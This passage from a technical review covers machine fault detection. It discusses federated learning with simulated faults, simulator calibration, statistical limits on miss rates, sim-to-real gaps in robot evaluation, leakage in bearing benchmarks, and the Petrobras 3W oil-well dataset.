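The top four accuracies are almost equal because training stopped at the target, so the useful comparison is speed. Simulated data may matter less than the method names suggest. In the published steps, only meta-learning goes back to the twin's data in every round. In parameter fusion, the server overwrites the twin's model with the blended one, so after the first round it is blending the sites' models with the previous shared model, and the twin's data can affect the result only through the starting parameters. Layer exchange makes more lasting use of the twin's data. Belay and colleagues also tried the reverse, taking early layers from the sites and later ones from the twin, and accuracy reached only 75.7% after 100 rounds. They conclude that early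 layers learn general features, which carry over better from simulation.

The study doesn't include a model trained on the twin's data alone, so it can't show what the federation added to the simulation. It also doesn't test rare faults, because the sites' data are slices of one dataset and the results don't cover a site that had never seen the attack.

### Reconstructing fault examples from the sites' models

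A federation can also produce artificial fault examples without a physical simulator. The usual form of federated distillation needs public data that all sites can use. Data-free distillation replaces those data with the output of a generator that has learned from the models themselves. Sun, Yan and colleagues, in *FedAlign* (2023), brought the idea to machine faults. Each round goes as follows:

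1. Each site trains on its own recordings and uploads its model, along with a count of its examples of each fault.
2. The server averages the models as in FedAvg.
3. The server trains a small generator that turns 64 random numbers and a fault label into artificial features.
4. The server trains the last layers of the shared model on these features.
5. Each site receives the shared model and the generator, and adds artificial features of every fault to its next round of training.

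Step 3 trains the generator to produce features for a fault that the sites' models diagnose as that fault, that fall where the shared model still disagrees with the sites' models, and that vary. For the first goal, the server weights the sites' models by their counts of the fault, as Qiu and colleagues do for the fault's output row, so plants that have never had the fault don't weaken the training signal.

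Sun and colleagues tested this on two sets of test-rig data, the CWRU bearings and a planetary gearbox. In the hardest test, each site had healthy recordings and one kind of fault, and the shared model had to recognise them all. These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Training | Bearings (10 conditions) | Gearbox (9 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| FedAvg | 54.3% | 44.9% |
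| FedGen, an earlier generator method | 77.4% | 49.4% |
| FedS-S, an earlier method for machine faults | 81.8% | 32.0% |
| FedAlign | 84.2% | 57.9% |
| Pooled data | 99.95% | 97.0% |

On the bearings, FedAlign's lead over FedS-S was smaller than the spread between runs, which was over four points for both methods. On the gearbox, FedAlign clearly beat every other federated method but still got about two in five diagnoses wrong. When every site had all the faults and only the loads and speeds differed, FedAlign added about one point at most to the accuracy of FedAvg, which already reached 99.9% on the bearings and 95.1% on the gearbox.

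The server draws the generator's fault labels in proportion to their total counts, so the generator gets little training on rare faults. The paper's experiments don't reveal this weakness because every condition had equally many examples overall. If 20 plants had 200,000 windows between them and 50 showed a particular fault, the server would draw that fault's label less than once per round on average, using the paper's settings of 50 steps of 64 labels per round. Drawing all labels equally often would be an easy fix, but the paper doesn't test it.

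The generator also can't produce faults that no site's model has learned. It reproduces sites' labelling mistakes too, and if only one site has a fault, that site's mistakes reach every site with no other data to offset them.

### Calibrating one simulator together

A physical simulator can represent a fault that no site has had, but it has to be fitted to data from real machines. *Personalized Federated Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Privacy-Preserving Modeling of Heterogeneous Distributed Systems* (Xie and Yan, 2026) notes that calibration methods usually assume all the data are in one place. *FedSysID* (Wang, Toso and Anderson, 2022) showed that several sites can do the fitting together with the FedAvg loop. The shared model predicts a machine's next state from its present state and control inputs. Each site adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the prediction error on its own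 measurements, and the server then averages the sites' parameters.

The researchers proved a limit on the error of the result. With ε for the largest difference between any two sites' machines, it has this form:

error at a site ≤ a / √(total number of recorded runs) + b × ε

The limit on error is the sum of two terms. The first comes from noise and shrinks as sites join. The second, called heterogeneity bias, comes from differences between machines and stays the same however many sites join. Suppose one site fitting alone has a noise error of 10%, and heterogeneity bias is 3%. With four equal sites the limit is 5% + 3% = 8%, and with 25 it is 2% + 3% = 5%, but it can never fall below 3%. If the bias were 12%, each site would do better alone, with its error of 10%.

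The original result covers linear systems. *Federated Nonlinear System Identification* (Tupe, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) extends it to nonlinear ones such as pendulums and quadrotor drones. The proof assumes that the right mathematical terms, such as the sine of the pendulum's angle, are already known and that the sites only have to find the coefficients. It also assumes random control inputs, which operators would be reluctant to apply to a plant in production.

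A site can keep its own correction for differences between sites. In *Fed-Sim* (2020), hospitals jointly train the parts of a CT-scan simulator that generate anatomy and tissue, while each hospital trains a local network to match its own scanner. Xie and Yan split each measurement into a shared function, a site's systematic deviation from it, a local remainder and noise. They report perfect fault classification on metal-press data with 13.77% of the cycles labelled. Their model is statistical, but the same split could be combined with a physical simulator. It wouldn't supply missing fault physics, because healthy recordings can calibrate only the simulation of the healthy machine.

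### Errors that every site shares

If all sites use one simulator, they share its mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Write each site's error as a common part plus a part of its own:

error of the average = common error + average of the sites' own errors

If the sites' own errors are independent and centered on zero, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of sites, but the error they share stays the same size.

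Suppose healthy machines vibrate at level 1 and a certain real fault at level 3, and each site sets its alarm threshold halfway between the healthy level and its simulated fault. Five sites with different simulators put the fault at 6, 2, 3, 2 and 2. Their thresholds are 3.5, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 2. The site with a threshold of 3.5 would miss the real fault on its own but catches it with the average. If all five sites use the simulator that puts the fault at 6, every threshold is 3.5 and so is the average, and the federation would miss the fault even with 500 sites. Real networks have many parameters, so even independent errors won't cancel this neatly.

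The formula for joint calibration accounts for noise and differences between machines, but it assumes the simulator's equations are right, so it doesn't cover this kind of error. If the simulator leaves out friction, all the sites fit the same incomplete equations, and their close agreement may look like a sign of accuracy.

A shared error can also lead the federation to discount the one site with better data. If nine sites train on a simulated fault with the wrong signature and a tenth has recordings of the real one, the tenth site's update is the outlier, and a median would discard it. The parameter fusion that Belay and colleagues use has a milder version of the problem, since it gives more weight to sites whose models resemble the twin's. A site with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 1.5 times as much as one with 0.5, even if the second site differs because its data are real.

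Their distillation test gives the most direct evidence of harm. All the sites learned from labels produced by one twin-trained model, and accuracy was ten points lower than with FedAvg, which used the real labels. With the data spread over 100 sites, distillation was still the weakest method and missed the target.

Sites could make their errors less alike by using simulators with different equations, since one program run with different settings would leave out the same effects each time. The server could also weight a fault's output row by real examples only, so that only sites with real recordings determine it. No published study has tested either remedy in a federation.

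It is also unsettled whether combining simulation with federated learning works better than using either alone. A fair experiment would withhold a fault from some sites' training data, then measure recall on real recordings of that fault after training with simulation alone, federation alone, and both. None of these studies did that, so the case for combining the methods rests mostly on reasoning.

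### Testing each new shared model on simulated faults

Simulated faults can also serve as a common test:

1. The federation generates a fixed set of simulated faults and matching healthy runs, and keeps it out of training.
2. After each round, or before each release, the server measures the new model's recall on every fault in the set.
3. The server withholds the model if recall on any fault has dropped noticeably below that of the model in service.
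4. Each site checks the model's false alarms on its own healthy recordings, and its recall on any real faults it has.
5. The site then replaces its old model, or keeps it.

The test would catch a round in which averaging or an outlier filter had erased the model's ability to detect a fault. Without the test, the server may have no way to detect this. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that the server usually holds no test data and relies on selected sites for evaluation, which can bias the result. If the selection leaves out the only plant with the fault, nobody measures recall on that fault.

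Validating an updated model before it goes live is not yet routine, even at a single plant. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) reports that few studies do it. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) shows one way to do it for 3D printing. A live model keeps working while an idle copy trains on new data, and the copy takes over only if its loss is lower at the 5% significance level. For fault detection, this rule would need a separate test for each fault, because recent operating data are nearly all healthy and a copy that had forgotten a rare fault could still have the lower loss.

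*FOGNITE* (Sobati-M., 2025) uses digital twins to vet task allocations and model updates in a federated smart grid, but it measures load balancing and energy use, not fault detection. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) offers some support for testing on artificial data. Its server uses a small validation set to evaluate models in a federation where some sites have wrong labels. Replacing the real validation images with generated ones changed the results by at most 0.65 points. However, image generators are trained on huge numbers of real pictures, and no fault simulator has a comparable supply of real faults.

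The test set should come from a different simulator than the training faults, because a model that has learned one simulator's mistakes will pass a test that contains the same mistakes. Sites can also test the model on real recordings without sharing them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes sending a model trained on synthetic data to the sites, which score it on their own real data. For example, a plant with the only four recordings of a fault could run the model on them and report how many it caught.

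## What a passed simulated test does and does not show

Suppose a shared model detects every fault in its simulated test set. The step from "it passed in simulation" to "it will catch the failure in service" depends on five premises:

1. The failure is among the scenarios that the simulator can produce.
2. The simulator reproduces the signal that the model relies on.
3. The tests reached the failure.
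4. The model and sensors in service are the ones the team tested.
5. Conditions in the plant stay as they were.

If any one of them is false, the model can pass and still miss the failure.

### Failures outside the scenario space

TSMC's engineers could not have simulated the polymer in their photoresist, because nobody knew a supplier could produce it. Engineers can also leave out a condition because they are sure it doesn't matter. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes assessors who asked whether a moderately critical piece of software depended on GPS signals. Its developers assured them that they had deliberately avoided any such dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

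Like those assessors, a test team can vary conditions that supposedly have no effect. For faults that nobody can foresee, a plant can add a detector that models only healthy operation. Testing the detector on types of fault left out of training gives a rough idea of how well it works, but the next unforeseen fault may resemble none of them.

### Signals the simulator gets wrong

The *FactoryNet* detectors passed in simulation but failed on real robots. Calibration fixed this for only one fault, using real recordings of that fault.

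Learned simulators, or world models, generate the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions, and they tend to show better outcomes than the robot would really achieve. *ProWorld* (2026) calls it an "interaction hallucination" when the simulator renders a missed grasp as a successful lift. A robot policy can therefore pass a simulated test that it should have failed.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often this happens. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object early, and executed the altered actions to see which ones failed. A world model fine-tuned on the standard data scored 80% of 484 verified failures as likely successes. Further training on verified failures and successes reduced this to 30–43% across four repaired models, but one of them rejected 38% of the successful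 runs, up from 31%. On a physical arm, the share of failures that looked like successes fell from 90% to 33% for one repaired model and 40% for another. The repair did not transfer to every set of tasks, and on one set it left the model no better than guessing.

### The same policies in simulation and on hardware

The most direct check is to run the same models in simulation and on real hardware. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, did this with eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, across five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what the robot's four cameras would show after each planned movement. The policy acted on the predicted images, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

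The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, although its success rates were lower than the real ones. The team then used an image editor to add cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and rebuilt the edited scenes by hand. For the strongest version, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance most and soft toys least. It also showed dangerous behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and in another scene it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the team staged the scenes with real props. However, the simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and in one an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

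Later studies report close agreement, usually as a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line:

- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. Opening and closing tasks had fewer real trials and wider error bars.
- *WorldComposer* (2026) found 0.91 over three tasks.
- *RoboWorld* (2026) found 0.989 for eight policies, using about 100 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor.
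- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found 0.983 for six policies with 90 matched sessions each.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates helps a team choose between models but doesn't show whether the chosen one is good enough. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. In *DREAM* (2026), the correlation was 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another, yet for nearly every policy the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one.

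How well simulated results agree with real ones also depends on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies on nine tasks in three existing simulators, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. For changes in lighting and image quality, one simulator's ranking had no relation to the real ranking. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since each real success rate came from about 45 trials and had a typical error of around seven percentage points. On real robots, unfamiliar objects lowered performance most, followed by changes of layout. Only the best of the three simulators reproduced that order.

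A simulator that gets success rates right can still get the failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator and a real humanoid robot. On one set of simulated tasks, the models' estimates of how often policies failed through bad planning or clumsy execution were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The model that best tracked success rates was still poor at tracking the stage at which each policy failed. The study also used pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply, for example because a basket had moved. The world models understated the change in 95.2% of these comparisons. Edge cases lie at such drops, so a world model can rank policies correctly and still miss the conditions under which the best one fails.

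### Failures the tests never reached

In August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed silently, so operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone down. Two processes had written to the same data at once, within a window of milliseconds. The manufacturer, GE Energy, said it had tested the software exhaustively and that the bug had not appeared in more than three million hours of operation.

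Random testing rarely hits a window that narrow. GE's engineers eventually reproduced the crash by slowing the system down and inserting delays while they fed it alarms. Importance sampling and the other search methods similarly push a simulator towards the conditions that cause failures. If such a search finds no failures, a team can claim at most an upper limit on the failure rate.

### How many trials a claim needs

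Suppose a model misses a share m of faults. The chance that it catches all n independent test faults is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A model that catches 300 out of 300 simulated faults has a miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. One miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound covers only faults drawn in the same way as the 300 tested. If those 300 divide evenly among ten types, each type has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. If they are small variations on 20 basic scenarios, the number of independent trials is closer to 20. Repeated testing also weakens the claim. A model with a true miss rate of 1% passes about one time in twenty. If a federation tested 20 such versions, each on 300 new faults, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64%.

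Where a model triggers a shutdown or another safety function, the international standard IEC 61508 sets targets at four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some apply to functions that act only when needed and others to functions that run continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list the failure-free record that each target needs at 95% confidence:

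| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

GE's alarm software had a record of three million hours of operation, equivalent to about 340 years on one machine, which would support a rate below one failure per million hours. But GE had more than 100 customers for the system. If each ran one copy around the clock, together they would accumulate nearly 900,000 hours a year, so a rate just below that limit would still allow almost one failure a year among them.

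A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on 100 computers would produce three million hours in little more than a day. Ladkin and Littlewood warn against just putting such numbers into the formula. The runs have to be independent, the team has to notice every failure, and the inputs must have exactly the same distribution in testing as in service. Simulation makes the first two conditions easier to meet, because engineers can reset the program and know which faults they put in, but it can't guarantee the third. The standard sets its targets for complete safety functions, including hardware, and not for software alone. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the target also applies to the software, and say they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown that software meets it.

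### A different model or different sensors

A simulated test with the sensor fixed in its ideal place would not show how a model's accuracy varies with sensor position, which can change when maintenance crews replace sensors and cables. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that a sensor's mounting direction affects its signal. In the bearing tests of *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment*, a model had perfect accuracy with the sensor at the motor's drive end under the heaviest load, but accuracy varied with sensor position and was generally lower under lighter loads.

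Teams can repeat the test with sensors missing, moved or noisy. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports that a system in nine factories of one company still detected at least about 94% of faults when it lost any single sensor channel other than temperature. A lost sensor leaves an obvious gap, so it is easier to handle than a sensor mounted the wrong way round, which still sends plausible data. Checking signals before diagnosis would help, but researchers have studied this much less than diagnosis itself, according to *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026), which proposes such a check.

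The installed model can also differ from the tested one. In a federation with personal layers, each plant runs its own version, so a pass by the shared model is weak evidence about how any plant's version would perform. Each plant would have to test the version it is about to install.

### Conditions that change

Ladkin gives the example of critical software with a maintenance mode, in which it no longer performs its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, but the supplier's operating records contain no such episodes. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though all the other inputs match the records.

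Plants change more than that when they switch materials, speeds or suppliers. The usual remedy is to watch for changes in the data and retrain the model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that this can make things worse if the apparent change comes from corrupted data, because retraining would fit the model to the corruption. It proposes rules under which the system retrains only if certain conditions hold and otherwise alerts a person. Every retrained model goes through a two-stage trial before full use and is replaced by the old model if it does badly.

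Engineers can check whether a retrained model still recognizes a rare fault by updating the simulator to the new conditions and running the simulated faults again.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

A team that can afford some real trials can use them to correct many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference. The team draws test conditions at random, runs some of them both on the machine and in the simulator, and runs many more in the simulator only. Then:

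estimate = average simulated result on the extra runs + average of (real − simulated) on the paired runs

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose engineers inject 100 faults on a test rig and the model detects 80. In the simulator, it detects 85 of the same faults and 88% of 2,000 others. The estimated real-world recall is 88% + (80% − 85%) = 83%.

The precision depends on how often the two results disagree on the same fault. Suppose they disagree on seven faults, with the model catching six only in the simulator and one only on the rig. The variance of the differences is then 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and the standard error of their average is √(0.0675/100) = 2.6 points. The small error from the extra runs raises this to 2.7, compared with 4.0 for the rig trials alone. Reaching 2.7 without the simulator would take about 220 rig trials. If the results disagreed on 25 faults instead,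 15 one way and 10 the other, the standard error would be 5.0 points, worse than using the rig trials alone.

Control variates guard against this by giving the simulator a weight, w:

estimate = average real result − w × (average simulated result on the pairs − average simulated result on the extra runs)

With a weight of w = 1, this is the same as prediction-powered inference. The best w is the covariance between real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated results.

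| Method | Disagreement on 7 faults | Disagreement on 25 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Rig trials alone | 80% ± 4.0 | 80% ± 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 83% ± 2.7 | 83% ± 5.0 |
| Control variates | 83% ± 2.6 (w = 0.86) | 80% ± 4.0 (w = 0.16) |

However, the team has to estimate the variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues found that the intervals from a control-variates method could contain the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. Their own method, SureSim, gives intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

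They tested it on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. Reaching that precision without the simulator would have taken over 25% more real trials. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving in real trials was about 20%. When they left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about zero and the simulator no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

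The method helps least with claims of very low miss rates, which matter most for rare failures. Suppose a model catches all 20 faults on the rig, the same 20 in the simulator and 1,000 more simulated ones. The formula gives a recall of 100% with no apparent error, but 20 matching pairs only show that the simulator and the rig disagree on fewer than about 14% of faults. The 20 rig trials alone limit the miss rate to 14%, so the simulated runs add nothing to the guarantee. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of real faults would still take tests on about 300 real ones.

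### Testing whether synthetic data help

A team faces a related decision earlier, when it must choose whether to train on the synthetic recordings it has generated. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for deciding with as little real data as possible. The team trains one model on the real data and another on the real and synthetic data together, then runs both on fresh real samples and subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. A positive difference means the synthetic data helped on that sample.

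If the synthetic data had no effect, positive and negative differences of the same size should be equally likely, so flipping their signs at random should often give an average at least as high as the observed one. If five samples give differences of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns, the one with no flips, reaches the observed average of 0.3. The chance of such a result if the data had no effect is therefore 1 in 32, or about 3%.

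An ordinary test of this kind needs a fixed number of samples, because looking at the result and then adding more data inflates the rate of false conclusions. Tao and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets:

1. The test starts with a stake of 1 and a small batch of real samples.
2. It flips the signs at random and bets that the flipped average will be lower than the real one. The stake grows if this is right and shrinks if it is wrong.
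3. If a batch halves the stake, the test moves to a new, larger batch and carries over what is left.
4. Once the stake reaches 10, the test declares the synthetic data useful.

If the data are useless, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten is at most 10%. The team can therefore stop or continue at any time.

In a task of scheduling data packets on a wireless network, the method identified 66% of the useful synthetic datasets after 16 test episodes, while an older sequential test based on average loss had identified almost none. In a second task, predicting maps of radio signal strength, it identified 57 of 123 useful datasets after 50 maps, while the older test had identified only 4 after 400. When the researchers scored the maps by how well they outlined areas of strong signal, both tests identified over 90% after 40 maps. Much of the method's advantage therefore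 depends on the measure. The rate of false conclusions stayed below 10%, although it reached 9.6% on the radio maps.

All three experiments used computer-generated data in place of real measurements, and none involved machine faults. The method also assumes that synthetic data can't make the model worse on average, which is doubtful for simulated faults, since they can teach a model to raise false alarms or to recognise the simulator. The older test doesn't need that assumption but takes more data. With either test, each rare fault has to be tested separately. For the four abrupt water increases in the Petrobras wells, a useless dataset would help on all four by chance one time in 16, or about 6%, so even a perfect result on those recordings couldn't meet the usual 5% standard.

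## Results on data from working plants

Most of the test results so far come from simulators and laboratory machines. Fewer come from working plants, and those differ in how much they prove. From weakest to strongest, the evidence that a fault detector works can be:

1. A split test-rig dataset. Researchers record faults that they made themselves on a laboratory machine, train on some of the recordings and test on the rest.
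2. Another machine. The test recordings come from a machine, or at least a component, that played no part in training.
3. Historical field data. The recordings come from machines in normal service whose faults developed by themselves, and researchers run the model on them afterwards.
4. A silent trial. The model runs on live data in a plant and logs its alarms, but nobody acts on them. Engineers later compare the log with what maintenance crews found.
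5. Faults caught in service. Crews act on the alarms, and the plant counts the faults caught, the faults missed and the false alarms.

The order is only a rough guide. Guo and colleagues used recordings from working pumps but took their training and test samples from the same pumps, which can overstate a model's performance more than a careful test on a second laboratory rig would.

### How laboratory benchmarks overstate accuracy

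Leakage occurs when a test set contains hints to the right answers that new data would lack. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), Vieira, Bauler and colleagues describe two kinds of leakage in bearing diagnosis. Segmentation-level leakage occurs when researchers cut one recording into windows and put some in the training set and others in the test set. Bearing-level leakage occurs when the same physical bearing appears in both sets, perhaps at different loads. Either way, a model can learn to recognise the individual bearing and remember which fault it has.

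Both kinds of overlap between training and test data can easily occur with the widely used CWRU recordings. The university's researchers cut small pits into bearings with electrical discharges and recorded each bearing for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads. They used only one bearing set-up for each combination of fault type, size and location, and only one pair of healthy bearings. Splitting the data by load therefore puts every faulty bearing in both the training and test sets, even though it looks like a strict test.

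Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, summarise two studies that re-scored models after removing most of the leakage. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, split the data by fault size instead of load, and their networks' accuracy fell from 95% to 53%. Guessing among the seven conditions would give about 14%. Abburi and colleagues trained on faults at one end of the motor and tested on faults at the other. The accuracy of one simple model, naive Bayes, fell from 85.8% with a random split to 69.5%.

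Neither study removed all the leakage, because the healthy pair had to appear in both the training and test sets. Both studies also changed the training set along with the test set, so the models may have done worse partly because they had trained on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues ruled out that explanation by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test recordings. For the CWRU data, they trained each network on three recordings, one for each type of fault, and left out the healthy bearings. They ran the same kind of test on data from Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa. The table gives the average AUROC of networks that took frequency spectra as input.

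| Test recordings | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Includes training bearings under other conditions or at another fault severity | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the CWRU data, the same networks were almost perfect on bearings they had seen, even at new loads, but only a little better than guessing on bearings they had not seen.

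Leakage can push a model's test score above the best accuracy possible on new bearings. Vieira and colleagues generated artificial data for 48 bearings, each with three weak signs of a fault and one strong mark unique to that bearing. The three signs allow at most 90.3% accuracy on a new bearing, but models tested on the bearings they had trained on scored higher. These leaky tests also ranked logistic regression, which can memorise many bearings at once, above a small decision tree, although the tree did better on new bearings once training included at least four bearings.

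Model rankings also changed on real recordings. With a full training set and no leakage, the best model on the CWRU data was a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) using a few standard vibration measurements. Its average AUROC was 0.85, against 0.75 for the best neural network. When Vieira and colleagues set the forest to catch 90% of each type of fault, it raised false alarms on 27% of the samples without an inner-race fault, 42% of those without an outer-race fault and 35% of those without a rolling-element fault, which is too many for a plant to use it by itself.

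Tests with data leakage are still normal practice. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 bearing papers from 2025 and found that eight split their windows at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results above 97%.

The same problem affects some of the federated results on CWRU recordings, including the 80% recall that Zhao and Zhang reported for a rare fault and FedAlign's 84.2% accuracy. Both tests had ten conditions. If each condition is one fault type at one size, as is usual with these data, it is also one physical bearing, so a model can only be tested on bearings it has trained on. The comparison between methods may still hold, since all had the same advantage, but neither figure predicts how well a model would do on a new bearing in a factory.

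Vieira and colleagues varied the number of distinct bearings in the training set while holding the total amount of training roughly constant, and AUROC rose with the number of bearings. This finding favours federated learning, because a plant gains little from recording its one bearing for another month, and federated training lets it learn from bearings at other plants.

A second weakness of these datasets is that the faults are artificial. According to *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023), the popular open collections come from bearings that researchers damaged by hand or overloaded until they failed. A leak-free split doesn't change that, so better evidence comes from machines that failed in normal operation.

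### The Petrobras oil-well dataset

The best-documented attempt to combine simulated failures with real ones is the 3W dataset, named after its three sources of data and its subject, wells. Vargas, Munaro and colleagues described the first version in 2019 in *A realistic and public dataset with rare undesirable real events*. The dataset grew out of a project to detect eight kinds of event that had caused most of the production losses at Petrobras's unit in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The company estimated the losses for 2016 at about 1.5 million barrels, worth roughly US$76 million.

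Four of the eight events were rare, which the team defined as making up less than 1% of the real recordings. The table compares the first version with the current one, 2.0.0, from 2025. The numbers of simulated and drawn cases of the rare events did not change.

| Event | Real, 2019 | Real, 2025 | Simulated | Drawn by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt increase in water and sediment | 5 | 4 | 114 | 10 |
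| Quick restriction in the production choke | 6 | 6 | 215 | 0 |
| Scaling (mineral deposits) in the production choke | 4 | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Hydrate (an ice-like plug) in the production line | 3 | 14 | 81 | 0 |

The real cases come from Petrobras's archives and keep their original flaws, including frozen sensors, missing readings and recordings of varying length. Experts marked when each event began and when the well settled into its new state.

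For the simulated cases, engineers used OLGA, a commercial program that models oil, gas and water flowing through pipes. They varied the main parameters step by step and discarded the runs that failed to converge. In the article on version 2.0.0, Vargas and colleagues list the limits of this method. All the runs use one model of one well, and the curves have no noise. A valve that closes at a steady rate represents a hydrate plug, so the simulated cases include nothing specific to hydrate formation. The 215 simulated choke restrictions are thus variations on one well and provide little information about how the event looks in the other 41.

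For the drawn cases, an expert took a printed chart template and drew the curve that each sensor would show during the event, then marked the axis scales and the start of each phase. A program scanned the paper and turned the curves into data. The method captures knowledge that nobody has put into equations, and it worked for scaling, which the team had not simulated. However, it covers only signatures that experts already know, and it depends on their memory and drawing.

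### Training on seven mixtures of real, simulated and drawn events

The 2019 article also defines a benchmark to test whether the artificial cases help. Researchers choose one event, hold out one real case for testing and train on seven mixtures of the remaining data. They repeat this until every real case has served as the test. The rules allow two events, the water increase and scaling in the choke, on the grounds that only these have cases from all three sources. However, the article's table lists no simulated cases of scaling. Vargas (2019) admits the mistake in a footnote in his doctoral thesis, *Base de dados e benchmarks para prognóstico de anomalias*. The benchmark therefore works only for the water increase, which has five real cases.

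In the thesis, Vargas ran the experiment with four standard algorithms based on decision trees, all with default settings. He kept one reading per minute, cut the recordings into windows and reduced each sensor's readings in a window to six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. Combining five held-out events, four algorithms and seven mixtures gave 140 tests, and each average below covers the 20 tests for one mixture.

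| Training data | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real and drawn | 0.904 | 0.131 |
| Real and simulated | 0.883 | 0.222 |
| Simulated only | 0.849 | 0.138 |
| Simulated and drawn | 0.799 | 0.230 |
| Real, simulated and drawn | 0.760 | 0.300 |
| Drawn only | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| Real only | 0.499 | 0.406 |

Adding artificial cases to the four remaining real ones raised the average score by about 0.4. Ten hand-drawn curves helped as much as 114 simulations. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Vargas found that only two mixtures, real with drawn cases and real with simulated cases, beat real data alone at the 5% significance level. The mixture of all three sources scored lower than either pair that included real data. This has no obvious explanation and may be chance, since the scores varied widely.

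The benchmark takes its healthy examples from the start of the same recordings that later show the event, whether real, simulated or drawn. A detector therefore can't separate healthy from faulty data by learning to recognise the simulator, as it could in many studies of simulated faults.

The thesis reports these scores as F1, but F1, precision and recall are identical in every row, down to the standard deviation. This happens when software pools the decisions on healthy and faulty windows before calculating, which makes all three measures equal to accuracy. A second experiment in the thesis supports this explanation. Its test set has equal numbers of normal and abnormal windows, and a dummy detector that calls every window normal scores exactly 0.500 on all three measures, although it detects no faults. The 0.904 is therefore most likely the share of windows classified correctly, and the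 recall on the water increase remains unknown.

Vargas did not keep the test sets balanced in the first experiment. Test sets are supposed to have equal numbers of healthy and faulty windows, but he relaxed this rule because the healthy period before some of the real water increases was too short. A score of 0.5 in this experiment therefore does not necessarily mean guessing.

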